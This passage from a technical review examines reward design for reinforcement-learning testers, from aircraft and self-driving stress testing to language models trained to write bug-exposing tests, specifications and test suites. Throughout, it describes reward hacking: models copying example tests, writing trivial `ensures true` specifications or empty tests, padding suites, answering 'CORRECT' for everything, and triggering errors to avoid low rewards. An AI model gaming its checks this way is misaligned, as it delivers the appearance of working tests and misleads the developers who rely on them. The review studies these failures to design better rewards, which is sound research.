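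Lee and colleagues ran two simulations side by side with the same seeds, one using ACAS X and the other its predecessor, TCAS, to filter out encounters that no system could handle. In this differential version, the agent gains a reward R_E if ACAS X fails and loses the same amount if TCAS fails, so the two cancel when both fail. TCAS serves the same purpose as a correct reference program in unit testing, although TCAS itself is fallible. The drawback is that the agent has little reason to look for faults that both systems share.

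The researchers kept the ten best results for each of 2,700 starting encounters. Of these 27,000 results, 28 contained a near mid-air collision with ACAS X, from only 10 encounters. With the two systems' roles reversed, the search found 39 with TCAS, from 22 encounters. This agrees with random simulations showing that ACAS X is safer, but results from the same encounter are not independent, so the 39% difference is less precise than it looks.

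Unless R_E is large, the differential reward can also be higher for an encounter without a failure than for one with a failure. If neither system fails, the agent receives the miss distance under TCAS minus the miss distance under ACAS X. Suppose ACAS X fails while TCAS keeps the aircraft 200 feet apart, which earns R_E + 200. In another encounter, the aircraft pass 300 feet apart under ACAS X and 900 feet apart under TCAS, which earns 600 without any failure. If R_E is below 400 and the likelihood penalties are similar, the second encounter earns more reward. R_E therefore has to exceed the largest difference in miss distance that the simulations can produce.

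### Thousands of failures, few distinct faults

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020), the agent received its entire reward at the end of each episode. It chose waypoints and winds for flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles, and a developmental flight-management program turned them into a path. A failure occurred when the length of a turn did not match its angle and radius. In 5,000 episodes, the agent found 4,394 failures, compared with 5 for random sampling and 24 for the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the most promising results. A search of routes from a real navigation database found no failures.

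These totals are a poor measure of the number of faults. Many failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, and others differed only slightly. The method is supposed to produce repetition, since the agent keeps refining a failure to make it more likely. But a designer who compared testers by their number of failures would reward them for finding the same fault thousands of times.

The terminal reward could also penalize the agent for finding a failure. It was log p − d for an ordinary episode and 100 times that for a failure, where d measured the distance from failure and became negative for severe ones. Because log p was negative in this setting, an episode just short of a failure earned about log p, while one just past the threshold earned about 100 log p, a far larger penalty. The factor of 100 increased the reward only when the failure was severe enough to outweigh the likelihood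 penalty. If a system's faults had all been mild, the agent would have learned to avoid them.

### Learning from the steps that matter

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, ran perhaps the cleanest comparison, because they kept the reward the same. A neural network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to a self-driving car and received a reward of 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning made no progress from the start. The dense version learned to cause crashes with the same algorithm, but it trained only on *critical* states, those in which a crash could happen within about a second.

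The method drops the uncritical steps and joins the remaining ones, so the final reward passes directly from each critical moment to the one before it. This removed 99.3% of the steps and 80.5% of whole episodes. Most of the time the other vehicles cannot cause a crash whatever they do, and training on those moments adds only noise. The designer still has to supply a measure of danger, and the agent may overlook some crashes if that measure misses a kind of danger. However, the agent cannot earn reward just by raising the measure.

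Feng and colleagues then estimated how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic, a harder task. Adaptive stress testing searches for a likely failure but does not estimate the total probability of failing. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, the surrounding traffic behaves dangerously at selected moments, and they weight each crash to correct for this. If a manoeuvre is 1,000 times as common in the tests as on real roads, a crash that depends on it counts as a thousandth of a crash. On a two-lane highway, the tests produced about 20,000 times as many crashes per episode as natural traffic. The method needed 91,000 tests on average to reach a given precision, compared with 190 million in natural traffic.

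In one version of this training, the agent gathered data with the policy it was currently learning. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the finished test environment underestimated the true crash rate. A designer who tracked only the number of crashes would have mistaken this for progress. The researchers avoided the problem by gathering all the data with one fixed policy. The crash rate then stayed constant during training, and the final estimates agreed with those from natural traffic.

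### What a simulator leaves out

A failure in a simulator may not exist in the real system, and accurate simulators are slow. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, used the backward algorithm to carry failures from a cheap simulator to a more accurate one. The table gives the number of steps in the accurate simulator until the first failure:

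| What the cheap simulator simplified | Direct search | Backward algorithm, new network | Backward algorithm, network from the cheap simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps five times as long | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Numbers rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| Tracking of the pedestrian switched off | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| A much simpler perception system | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible |

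The searches also used between 25,600 and 112,000 steps in the fast simulator. In two cases, with rounded numbers and with tracking switched off, those steps alone outnumbered the steps of the direct search, so the method saved time only because each fast-simulator step took little time. In an industrial simulator from Nvidia, the method found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours. At that speed, a direct search of 45,000 steps would take more than four days. If training could not reproduce a failure after moving back along the recording five times in a row, the method discarded the failure as an error of the fast simulator. Reusing the earlier network was usually faster than training a new one, but in several other trials it found no failure where a new network found one.

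This approach filters out false failures but does not reveal failures that the simpler simulator cannot produce. The researchers acknowledge that starting from known failures may make others harder to find. A search that finds no failures is also ambiguous. For the encounters in which Lee and colleagues found no near mid-air collision, they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) is relevant to the second possibility because it recommends spreading tests evenly when nobody knows where failures lie and the hardest tasks have exposed none.

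The probabilities also come from a model. In the first driving tests, the average pedestrian kept walking at the same speed and in the same direction whether or not a car was coming. In the aircraft simulator, the simulated pilots did not receive the early warnings that real pilots get about nearby traffic, so sudden dives towards another aircraft were even rarer in reality than the model predicted. Such errors change which failures look likely, and the agent cannot detect them.

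Test results can correct some of these errors. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) first trains a model to predict where a stand-in agent will fail. It then measures the gap between those predictions and the real agent's probability of failure, and updates the model as test results come in. Feng and colleagues went further and put a real car on two physical test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic, though the other drivers' behaviour still came from a model.

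## Experiments with language models trained to write tests that expose a bug

A language model that tests programs usually receives a task description and a program that may be wrong, then writes an input and the expected output, such as 1900 and "false" for the leap-year function. As the leap-year tests showed, rewarding soundness alone leads to trivial tests, and rewarding tests just for making the program fail leads to nonsensical ones. Rewarding only sound tests that the wrong program fails rules out both, but a weak model may then almost never receive a reward, so most of its GRPO groups provide no training signal.

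### Test Cases Scaling

Xu and colleagues reward the two properties one after the other. Their method, Test Cases Scaling, trains a single model both to solve programming problems and to test the solutions. It uses 6,318 competition problems, each with at least 50 test cases and a solution that passes all of them. That solution, C*, is the reference. In Stage 1, a test with input I and expected output O earns

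$$R_1 = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C^*(I) = O \text{ and the test is not an example from the problem} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Problem descriptions usually include example tests, and copying one would be the easiest way to write a sound test. The ban covers only exact copies, so a model could get around it with a small change, such as replacing 2024 with 2028 in a leap-year test. Xu and colleagues rely on Stage 2 to make such tests worthless.

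Stage 2 begins when about 75% of the tests in the training batches are sound, which is roughly where the Stage 1 learning curve flattens. The model with 1.5 billion parameters got there after 200 steps and the one with 7 billion after 40. From then on, each prompt contains a program C_wrong that the model itself wrote recently and that fails at least one of the problem's test cases. The reward becomes

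$$R_2 = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C^*(I) = O,\ C_{\text{wrong}}(I) \neq O \text{ and the test is not an example} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The test has to expose only the program in the prompt, and a crash or timeout of that program counts as a failure. A sound test that exposes nothing now earns zero. The Stage 1 reward ends at the switch, so the model cannot keep collecting it instead of finding bugs.

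Some invented numbers show why the smaller model earned almost nothing for many steps when it started with the Stage 2 reward, and why Stage 1 helps. If 20% of a model's tests are sound and 5% of the sound ones expose the bug, 1% of its tests earn a reward, and 85% of groups of 16 tests contain no success. If Stage 1 raises soundness to 75%, 3.75% of tests earn a reward and 54% of groups contain no success, even if the model is no better at finding bugs.

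### What each stage contributed

To evaluate the models, Xu and colleagues had each one write 16 programs per problem on TACO, the collection that also supplied the training problems, and 32 on LiveCodeBench, a second benchmark. The model wrote one test for each program. The researchers then ran every program on all the tests and chose the program that passed the most. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

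| Model | TACO, one attempt | TACO, chosen by own tests | LiveCodeBench, one attempt | LiveCodeBench, chosen by own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 5.6 | 5.8 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| 1.5B, imitation | 9.4 | 15.1 | 17.2 | 24.3 |
| 1.5B, Test Cases Scaling | 12.3 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 27.5 |
| 7B, untrained | 14.4 | 18.7 | 28.6 | 43.0 |
| 7B, imitation | 18.9 | 27.3 | 32.1 | 44.7 |
| 7B, Test Cases Scaling | 24.1 | 35.4 | 37.0 | 48.8 |

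The imitation models learned from a larger model's correct programs and from tests that had exposed particular wrong programs. These tests were the same kind that earn a reward in Stage 2, but they came only from a fixed collection.

Better programs alone do not explain the gains. A 1.5B model trained only on writing programs solved 11.2% of TACO problems in one attempt, and using its own tests to choose among its programs raised this only to 11.9%. For a model trained only on writing tests, the same method raised the share from 7.9% to 15.4%.

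Another comparison isolates the effect of Stage 2. The 7B model chose among 16 programs for each TACO problem, using the available public tests with or without tests it had written. When the model was trained with the Stage 1 reward alone, its tests were sound but added little to the public ones, raising accuracy from 35.8% to 36.7%. After both stages, adding its tests raised accuracy from 36.3% to 39.4%.

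Using poor tests to choose among programs can give slightly worse results than a single attempt. When the tests came from CodeRM-8B, a test generator trained by imitation, the programs chosen from the trained 7B model's output solved 23.7% of TACO problems, compared with 24.1% for a single attempt.

Xu and colleagues discuss reward hacking when explaining their design, but they mostly measure whether the tests were useful. The tester's reward does not include accuracy in choosing programs, so a tester that had learned only to exploit the reward would probably have done badly on that measure. The accuracy results are therefore reasonable evidence against widespread gaming, but they would not reveal a smaller share of near-copies, which the researchers did not count. Training took about 720 GPU hours for the smaller model and 960 for the larger.

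### How many tests a reliable choice needs

Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on how often this method picks a wrong program. Suppose there are N programs, at least one of them correct, and K tests in total. Let α be the probability that a test is unsound. Let δ be the probability that a test is sound and catches a particular wrong program, taking the wrong program that is hardest to catch. If the tests are independent and δ is greater than α, then

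$$\Pr(\text{wrong choice}) \leq (N-1)\,e^{-K(\delta-\alpha)^2/2}.$$

The proof compares a correct program's score with that of one wrong program. Each test changes the gap by at most 1. The gap grows when a sound test catches the wrong program, which happens with probability at least δ. It can shrink only when a test is unsound, which happens with probability α. The expected gap after K tests is therefore at least K(δ − α), and the wrong program can win only if the actual gap is zero or negative. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its mean, the probability of this is at most the exponential term. Summing this bound over at most N − 1 wrong programs gives the result.

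For N = 16 and δ − α = 0.3, the bound is:

| Tests in total, K | Bound on the probability of a wrong choice |
|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 |
| 64 | 0.84 |
| 128 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.002 |

At K = 16, the number of tests in the main TACO experiment, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the maximum possible probability. With a margin of 0.1 instead of 0.3, it would take 1,800 tests for the bound to reach 0.002. In practice, extra tests helped only a little. The 7B model's accuracy on TACO rose from 35.4% with one test per program to 36.4% with four.

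The condition that δ exceeds α can fail when programs and tests share a mistake. Suppose one program omits the century exception and returns `year % 4 == 0`, and the tester makes the same mistake. Its tests for 1900 expect "true", so it never writes a sound test that catches this program, and δ is zero. The wrong program also passes each of these tests, while a correct one fails. If 5% of the tests are like this, the wrong program passes ten more tests than a correct one, on average, after 200 tests, and adding more tests makes the wrong choice more certain. Since one model writes both the programs and the tests here, shared mistakes seem likely.

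### HarnessLLM: partial credit for a good input

Much of the difficulty comes from having to predict the correct output. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HarnessLLM*, train a model to write a *harness* instead, a short program that generates inputs and checks the outputs. To test a sorting function, for example, a harness can generate random lists and check that each result is in order and contains the original numbers. The reward depends on the program under test, f, and a reference program, g:

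$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ passes and } f \text{ fails} \\ 0.1 & \text{otherwise, if some input gives different outputs for } f \text{ and } g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A harness receives no reward if its input crashes the reference. It receives a reward of 0.1 if its input is good but its check is bad.

When a group has only two outcomes, the size of the reward cancels out in GRPO, so the partial reward of 0.1 has the same effect as a reward of 1 while no harness succeeds. If one harness in a group of eight gets 1, three get 0.1 and four get 0, the advantages are about 2.6, −0.2 and −0.5. Once a harness succeeds, GRPO therefore mildly discourages those that got only the partial reward. The model can collect the partial reward only once per answer, so it can't gain more by repeating the same step.

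Before reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model imitated successful harnesses from a model eight times its size, which gave it a reasonable success rate to start from. On 100 buggy programs from Codeforces, a programming competition site, the results were as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Some input exposes the bug | Reference fails the test | Valid test exposes the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
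| 32B, untrained, harness | 80.4 | 33.9 | 54.8 |
| 4B after imitation, harness | 82.5 | 46.9 | 46.0 |
| 4B after reinforcement learning, harness | 91.8 | 19.1 | 74.4 |
| 4B after reinforcement learning, expected outputs | 89.8 | 21.0 | 72.2 |

Most of the improvement came from better checks. During reinforcement learning, the share of harnesses with a good input rose by 9 percentage points, while the share that correctly exposed the bug rose by 28. The model had already learned to find good inputs during the imitation stage, so the 0.1 reward may have contributed little. Liu and colleagues do not report a run without it.

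Requiring the reference program to pass rules out arbitrary invalid tests, but in theory a random check could still earn reward. A check that ignores the output and fails half the time would pass the reference and fail the other program in a quarter of cases, for an average reward of at least 0.25. A harness that actually checks the output earns more against easy bugs but might not against hard ones. Running every harness several times would reveal the randomness. There is no sign that the model learned to write random checks, and using the harnesses to choose among eight programs raised a 32B model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 63.5% to 69.5%, which random checks could not do.

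Liu and colleagues found that their models wrote fewer tests as training went on. The version that states expected outputs could write up to 20 tests per answer but settled on about two. One unsound test invalidates the whole answer, so if each test is sound 90% of the time, 81% of two-test answers are valid but only 35% of ten-test answers are. The researchers reasonably describe this as learning the best number of tests, though it is best only for this reward. Reinforcement learning took about 1,500 GPU hours for the harness model and 1,150 for the version with expected outputs.

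### ATGen: a permanent reward for soundness

Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, add up three equally weighted rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{sound}} + R_{\text{bug}} + R_{\text{format}}.$$

The model gets the reward for exposing the bug only if its expected output is correct, so it gains nothing by making the program fail with a nonsensical answer. However, if each part of the reward is worth 1, a well-formatted test with a correct expected output scores 2 out of 3 even when it exposes nothing. Unlike the Stage 1 reward in Test Cases Scaling, this partial reward never stops.

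One comparison weakens the claim that a combined reward is too sparse. A model rewarded only for sound tests that exposed the bug succeeded with 29.7% of its tests, compared with 30.3% when it was given all three rewards. This is probably because the model already succeeded sometimes before training. Even the smaller of the two trained models started with a 6.6% success rate, enough for about a third of groups of six attempts to contain a success. Staging matters more for a model whose initial success rate is close to zero.

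A third version rewarded correct outputs and bug-exposing inputs separately. Compared with the original reward, the share of inputs that exposed the bug rose from 47.1% to 62.6%, but the share of correct outputs fell from 65.6% to 44.7%. The share of tests with both a bug-exposing input and a correct output barely changed, at 30.1%. Inputs that expose bugs are often unusual cases, for which the correct output is harder to work out.

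Li and colleagues then made the bugs harder to expose. GPT-4o-mini wrote several solutions to a problem, and they kept one that passed the tester's current test but failed the human-written ones. This raised the 7B model's success rate from 34.0% to 37.0%, about 27 more of the 911 programs in the test set. When they instead asked GPT-4o-mini to plant a bug, success fell from 36.2% to 32.7% while output accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.3%. They suggest that the artificial bugs were hard to learn from, so training shifted the 7B model toward the easier reward for soundness. That would be a mild form of gaming the reward, but success and output accuracy both fell in a second version of the experiment, so the evidence is mixed.

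A later comparison gives a clearer picture. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, evaluated ATGen alongside their own method, SCALF, on 437 tasks. Their figures divide each model's tests as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Sound, exposes the bug | Sound, exposes nothing | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untrained | 11.0 | 28.8 | 60.2 |
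| ATGen-7B | 25.9 | 56.3 | 17.9 |
| SCALF-7B | 28.8 | 58.6 | 12.6 |

ATGen's success rate is more than twice the untrained model's, but more than half of its tests have a correct output and don't expose the bug. ATGen still rewards such tests, and so does SCALF, which gives one point for a correct output and one for an input that exposes the bug.

Another part of SCALF's reward does guard against gaming. A second model scores each step of the reasoning, but these scores count only if the finished test is sound and exposes the bug, so a failed test earns nothing extra for steps that merely look good. If a test's input exposes the bug but its expected output is wrong, Gan and colleagues get the right output from the reference and train the model towards the predictions it makes when it can see that output.

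### UTRL: a tester and a coder in competition

Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, provide the most direct evidence of gaming, because they removed their safeguards and looked at the tests that resulted. Their method, UTRL, trains two separate models in turn. The tester writes a whole suite of tests, and the coder writes programs that try to pass them. The tester's reward is

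$$R = 0.85 \cdot \frac{\text{programs caught}}{8} + 0.15 \cdot \frac{\text{sound tests}}{\max(\text{all tests},\ 12)}.$$

The first term counts how many of eight programs from the coder fail at least one sound test. The second is the number of sound tests divided by the total number of tests in the suite, or by 12 if the suite has fewer than 12 tests.

Without that minimum of 12, the tester collapsed to writing two or three basic tests copied from the problem description. Soundness accounted for only 15% of the reward, but that was enough to cause the collapse. A suite of 12 tests, 57% of them sound, earns 0.086 for soundness, while two copied examples earn the full 0.15. The longer suite makes up the difference only if it catches at least 0.6 more programs out of eight on average, and many wrong programs probably fail the basic examples anyway. With the minimum in place, two copied tests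 earn just 0.025. Xu and colleagues blocked the same shortcut by banning copies. UTRL's rule still gives full soundness credit to 12 easy tests.

Lee and colleagues also varied the weight on catching programs. After 50 training steps, they used each tester to choose among 32 programs for each of 945 problems:

| Weight on catching programs | Sound tests, per cent | Problems solved, per cent |
|---|---|---|
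| 0 | 64.3 | 13.1 |
| 0.85 | 57.2 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 49.7 | 11.5 |

With a weight of 1, the tester is not penalized for unsound tests, and half of its tests were unsound. With a weight of 0, it is not rewarded for finding bugs, yet it did almost as well as with the mixed reward and clearly better than the untrained model, which reached 9.8%. Rewarding soundness alone therefore improved the tester more than the dilemma suggests. When most programs are bad, even simple tests help to sort them. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, public tests had already removed the programs with obvious faults, and rewarding soundness alone helped little.

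The competition also makes the reward hard to interpret. When Lee and colleagues replaced the coder with a better-trained one, the tester's score for catching programs fell from 0.626 to 0.375, then recovered only to 0.447 with more training. Its tests were nonetheless better at choosing programs than before, so the lower reward did not mean that the tester had got worse. A third round brought no notable improvement. The final tester's suites led to the right program for 14.9% of problems, compared with 20.3% for the human-written suites.

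### The limits of a reference solution

All four methods depend on a trusted reference solution during training. UTRL needs only that solution, while the other three also use existing test suites to find or confirm wrong programs. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that methods without a reference program may still depend on reference tests. It also notes that treating the reference as correct assumes that the reference meets the requirements and that the test does not check incidental behaviour.

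An input that the problem does not allow can violate the second assumption. Suppose a problem specifies a list with at least one number, and the tester submits an empty list. If the reference program happens to print 0 and the wrong program crashes, the test receives the full Stage 2 reward in Test Cases Scaling, although neither program had to handle that input. The proof of the reliability bound assumes that all inputs are allowed, but the reward does not check this. Liu and colleagues found a related issue in one of their benchmarks, where the descriptions often didn't specify which inputs were allowed. They had a language model add the missing rules and adapt the reference programs.

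Running a test on several correct programs can catch some of these cases. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a tester for bugs in real software projects. The tester loses 0.2 if it submits no valid test, and gets 0 if its test passes on the buggy version or fails on the repaired one. Otherwise it earns 0.2, 0.5 or 1, depending on how accurately the test separates correct from incorrect repairs among up to eight other attempts. A test that requires the exact wording of an error message might accept the reference repair but reject every other correct one, and would then earn only 0.2.

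Training raised the share of tests that failed on the buggy version and passed on the repaired one from 22.2% to 62.2%. Test quality also affected repair. A repair agent solved 61.2% of tasks without generated tests but 57.3% with tests from the untrained tester. After Tao and colleagues trained both agents, the repair agent solved 68.3% without tests and 72.6% with them.

Their reward may also be exploitable, because training ignores the whole attempt if a technical error occurs while the test runs on the other repairs. A tester likely to get a below-average reward would do better to cause such an error, much as Cursor's agent learned to produce broken tool calls.

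HarnessLLM, ATGen and stage 2 of Test Cases Scaling train only on programs with a known bug, so the tester never learns that a program may have no bug. When it is given a correct program, it can produce a failure only by writing an unsound test. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes an experiment in which half of the programs are correct and the model may answer "CORRECT" instead of giving a counterexample. That answer earns 0.3 for any program, even a buggy one, while a valid counterexample earns r. If r is 1, a model whose counterexamples succeed less than 30% of the time gets more reward by calling every program correct, including those it could tell were buggy.

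## Experiments on partial credit for test suites and on models that write both code and tests

A model that writes whole test suites, or both the tests and the code, has more ways to earn reward without finding bugs. It can write checks that accept almost anything, pad the suite with tests that catch nothing new, or write easy tests for its own code. Researchers have observed the first two during training. They have argued that the third, called collusion, could happen, but have not yet measured it.

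### Checks that accept almost anything

Coverage is the easiest reward to satisfy this way, as the `is not None` test for the leap-year function showed. Huang, Harman and colleagues expect that rewarding coverage would encourage such assertions, so they give it no weight in Ockhamareto, their method for training test writers. They did not train a model on coverage to check this.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation* (2023), Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues rewarded properties of a test that a program can check without running it. Their model, a version of OpenAI's Codex, wrote tests in C#. Before training, about a third of its tests contained no assertion, and about a third never called the method under test. The model received −1 for a syntax error, and otherwise one point for each property the researchers had chosen for that run. The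 four main properties were containing an assertion, calling the method, not repeating an assertion, and avoiding conditional logic and exception handling.

An empty test has the last two properties, so it would earn two of the four points. An `is not None` assertion would earn all four. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model, the model produced empty tests, as well as repeated assertions and comments. They got stable training by first fine-tuning the model on good examples and then choosing the checkpoint with the best overall quality on separate projects.

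The best version received points only for calling the method and avoiding conditional logic. Of its tests, 99.6% had correct syntax and 96.5% contained an assertion, although assertions were not rewarded. Rewarding assertions alone gave 92.8%. Steenhoek and colleagues suggest that method calls and assertions go together because a third of the method calls in their data sit inside assertions. Rewarding all four properties gave only 89.8%, perhaps because the model learned to earn partial credit rather than satisfy all four. The researchers did not compile or run the tests, so it is unknown whether any of these models got better at finding faults.

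Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, show quantitatively that a trivial specification can score higher than a serious attempt. They trained models to write specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that tries to prove that a program meets its specification. Like an oracle, a specification determines which outputs are acceptable for each input. However, the verifier cannot detect when a specification is too lenient. For example, every program satisfies `ensures true` because it places no requirements on the output.

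The reward therefore has four stages. A model earns 0.05 for an answer that contains Dafny code, another 0.15 if the code compiles, and another 0.30 if it verifies. The last 0.50 depends on the share of wrong outputs the specification rejects. The researchers created these wrong outputs by running the program and altering its results, so they serve much the same purpose as mutants. In one example, the program returns the largest number in a list. A specification that only requires the result to be at least as large as every element accepts 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. It rejects one of four wrong outputs and earns 0.625 in total. A stricter specification, which also requires the result to be in the list, rejects three and earns 0.875.

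With the same weights, the trivial specification `ensures true` would receive a reward of 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify receives 0.20. In a GRPO group with one trivial specification and seven such failed attempts, the trivial one would have an advantage of about 2.6. Huang, Zhang and colleagues therefore give trivial specifications a reward of zero, which changes that advantage to −2.6. They also give zero to answers that change the program or tell the verifier to assume something without proof.

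They did not train a model without the zero rule, so it is unclear how often the model would have written empty specifications. The rule may also miss specifications that are almost empty. The program in the example returns −1 for an empty list, so "the result is at least −1" is true of every output. That specification rejects none of the four wrong outputs, but it would still earn 0.50 unless the rule treated it as trivial.

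The researchers removed two of the reward stages, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With the full reward, the model's specifications rejected 22.2% of wrong outputs, and 4.4% of its answers verified. Without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, the rejection rate fell to 19.1%. Without the reward for verification, the rejection rate rose to 29.4%, but the share of answers that verified was below the 1.7% measured before reinforcement learning. The model had learned to write strict specifications that the verifier could not prove, which are the counterpart of unsound tests.

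### Suites padded with redundant tests

Rewarding the mutation score of a whole suite doesn't discourage tests that catch no new mutants, because adding a sound test can raise the score but never lower it. GRPO also gives every token in a suite the same advantage, so if one excellent test lifts a suite above the group's average, training reinforces the useless tests in that suite too. In UTRL, by contrast, the tester wrote too few tests.

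Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, reward each test only for mutants that no earlier test in the suite has caught. The reward for test number t is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -c & \text{if the test fails on the correct program} \\ -0.5\,e^{t/10} & \text{if it passes but catches no new mutant} \\ 0.05\,q_t + \beta\,\Delta_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here Δ_t is the weighted number of newly caught mutants, β is a positive constant, and q_t is a score for assertion quality. The score is higher for exact comparisons than for vague ones, and it is capped so that the model cannot keep raising it by adding assertions. The penalty for a redundant test is 0.55 if it comes first and 1.36 if it comes tenth. The paper gives c as 1 in one place and 10 in another. With c = 1, a redundant test would be penalised more than an unsound one from the seventh test onward.

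The total reward is the sum of these rewards divided by the square root of the number of tests, which also discourages padding. For example, if the first test earns 3 and a second would earn 1, adding the second lowers the total from 3 to 4/√2 ≈ 2.8, so the model does better to leave it out even though it catches something new. In general, another test raises the total only if it earns more than 41% to 50% of the average reward per test so far, depending on the length of the suite.

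Zhu, Wang and colleagues started from CodeRM-8B, the test generator trained by imitation, and evaluated their model on HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python problems:

| Model | Mutation score, per cent | Tests per suite |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRM-8B | 45.5 | 7.6 |
| MIST-RL | 74.0 | 6.1 |
| MIST-RL, earlier tests ignored when rewarding caught mutants | 65.1 | not given |
| MIST-RL, no penalty for redundant tests | still high | 14.2 |

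Without the penalty, test suites grew to nearly twice the length of the starting model's, which is fairly direct evidence of padding. When the reward did not account for what earlier tests had caught, the model wrote simple, repetitive tests.

MIST-RL improved the mutation score much more than it improved the choice of programs. Its mutation score was 28.5 percentage points higher than CodeRM-8B's. When the researchers used the tests to choose among ten programs per problem, they solved 48.8% of the problems with MIST-RL and 45.7% with CodeRM-8B, a difference of five problems. With 20 programs per problem, the difference was two problems.

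### Rewarding small suites and individual tests

Ockhamareto writes the whole suite in one answer. Its basic reward is 0.2 times the share of sound tests plus 0.8 times the mutation score, or zero if the suite does not run. Huang, Harman and colleagues add two mechanisms to this basic reward.

The first is a bonus for suites that no other suite in their group of eight dominates. One suite *dominates* another if it is at least as good and no larger, and is either better or smaller. In an example with four suites that contain only sound tests, one catches 60% of the mutants with three tests, a second 60% with eight, a third 70% with eight, and a fourth 10% with one. The first suite dominates the second, which gets no bonus. The other three each get 0.15, plus up to 0.15 more for having fewer tests.

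The bonus avoids setting a fixed penalty per test, but it has a loophole. Under the researchers' definition, a larger suite can never dominate a smaller one, so a suite that gives up quality to be smaller can still earn the bonus. The researchers state that such a suite will earn nothing because a larger and better suite dominates it. The single test that catches 10% therefore receives the full 0.30, equivalent to 37.5 percentage points of mutation score. Its total reward is still the lowest in this example, at 0.58, so the default weights seem small enough to prevent trouble.

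The second device gives each test credit of its own. It counts the mutants that each test was the first to catch, divides by the number of mutants, subtracts the average over the suite and multiplies by 0.5. Huang, Harman and colleagues work through a suite in which three tests are the first to catch 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants:

| Test | Share caught first | Minus the average of 0.14 | Added to each token's advantage |
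|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| 2 | 0.02 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.00 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

Training can now encourage the first test and discourage the other two, even though all three are in the same answer. The second test loses credit despite catching two mutants that the first one missed. For this calculation, the program must match each test to its tokens, which worked for only 67.8% of the suites in training. The rest received ordinary GRPO updates.

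The researchers compared four versions of Qwen3.5-4B, including their own reconstruction of MIST-RL. Plain GRPO used the basic reward without either device. The first three columns of results are for 2,126 Python functions. The last is for CodeContests, where wrong programs by human contestants took the place of mutants:

| Training | Mutation score, per cent | Tests counted | Sound tests, per cent | Human errors caught, per cent |
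|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 2.53 | 27.6 | 11.6 |
| Plain GRPO | 18.9 | 3.43 | 42.0 | 10.0 |
| MIST-RL | 31.3 | 4.67 | 72.7 | 32.4 |
| Ockhamareto | 49.9 | 2.60 | 68.8 | 44.6 |

Only the first five tests in a suite count, and suites that do not run score zero, apparently for size as well. The first three models actually wrote 12 to 16 tests per function, while Ockhamareto wrote about three. The untrained model's reported suite size of 2.53 therefore suggests that only about half of its suites ran, and the rise to 3.43 under plain GRPO suggests that about 69% did. Dividing the mutation scores by these shares gives roughly 28% per working suite for both models. Plain GRPO seems to have taught the model to write suites that run, but not suites that catch more mutants. The rise in reported size is also poor evidence that plain GRPO caused padding, because the untrained model's suites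 were already long.

Ockhamareto's first test alone caught 33.3% of the mutants, more than MIST-RL's first five tests, so its advantage does not depend on the limit of five tests.

Further runs changed one weight at a time:

| Weight of credit for individual tests | Weight of the size bonus | Mutation score, per cent | Tests counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 0.15 (default) | 49.9 | 2.60 |
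| 0 | 0.15 | 41.2 | 3.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 45.4 | 2.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 43.1 | 2.18 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 40.0 | 3.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 47.2 | 2.31 |

Either device alone raised the score from 18.9% to about 40%, and using both added another 9 or 10 percentage points. Doubling the size bonus produced shorter suites that caught slightly less. This is to be expected from the loophole, since the doubled bonus gives the smallest suite a reward equivalent to up to 75 percentage points of mutation score.

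Too much credit for individual tests caused a different problem. At a weight of 0.75, the share of valid suites fell from 85% to 73%, and the mutation score fell from 49.9% to 43.1%. Dividing each score by the share of valid suites gives about 59% per valid suite at both weights, so the score fell almost entirely because more suites were invalid.

Mutation score is both the main part of Ockhamareto's reward and the main measure of its success, so a model that had learned only to catch artificial mutants would still score well. The best check against this is the CodeContests results, which use human errors. Ockhamareto's lead over MIST-RL shrank there from 18.6 to 12.2 percentage points but remained large. Plain GRPO did worse on CodeContests than the untrained model, although more of its tests were sound.

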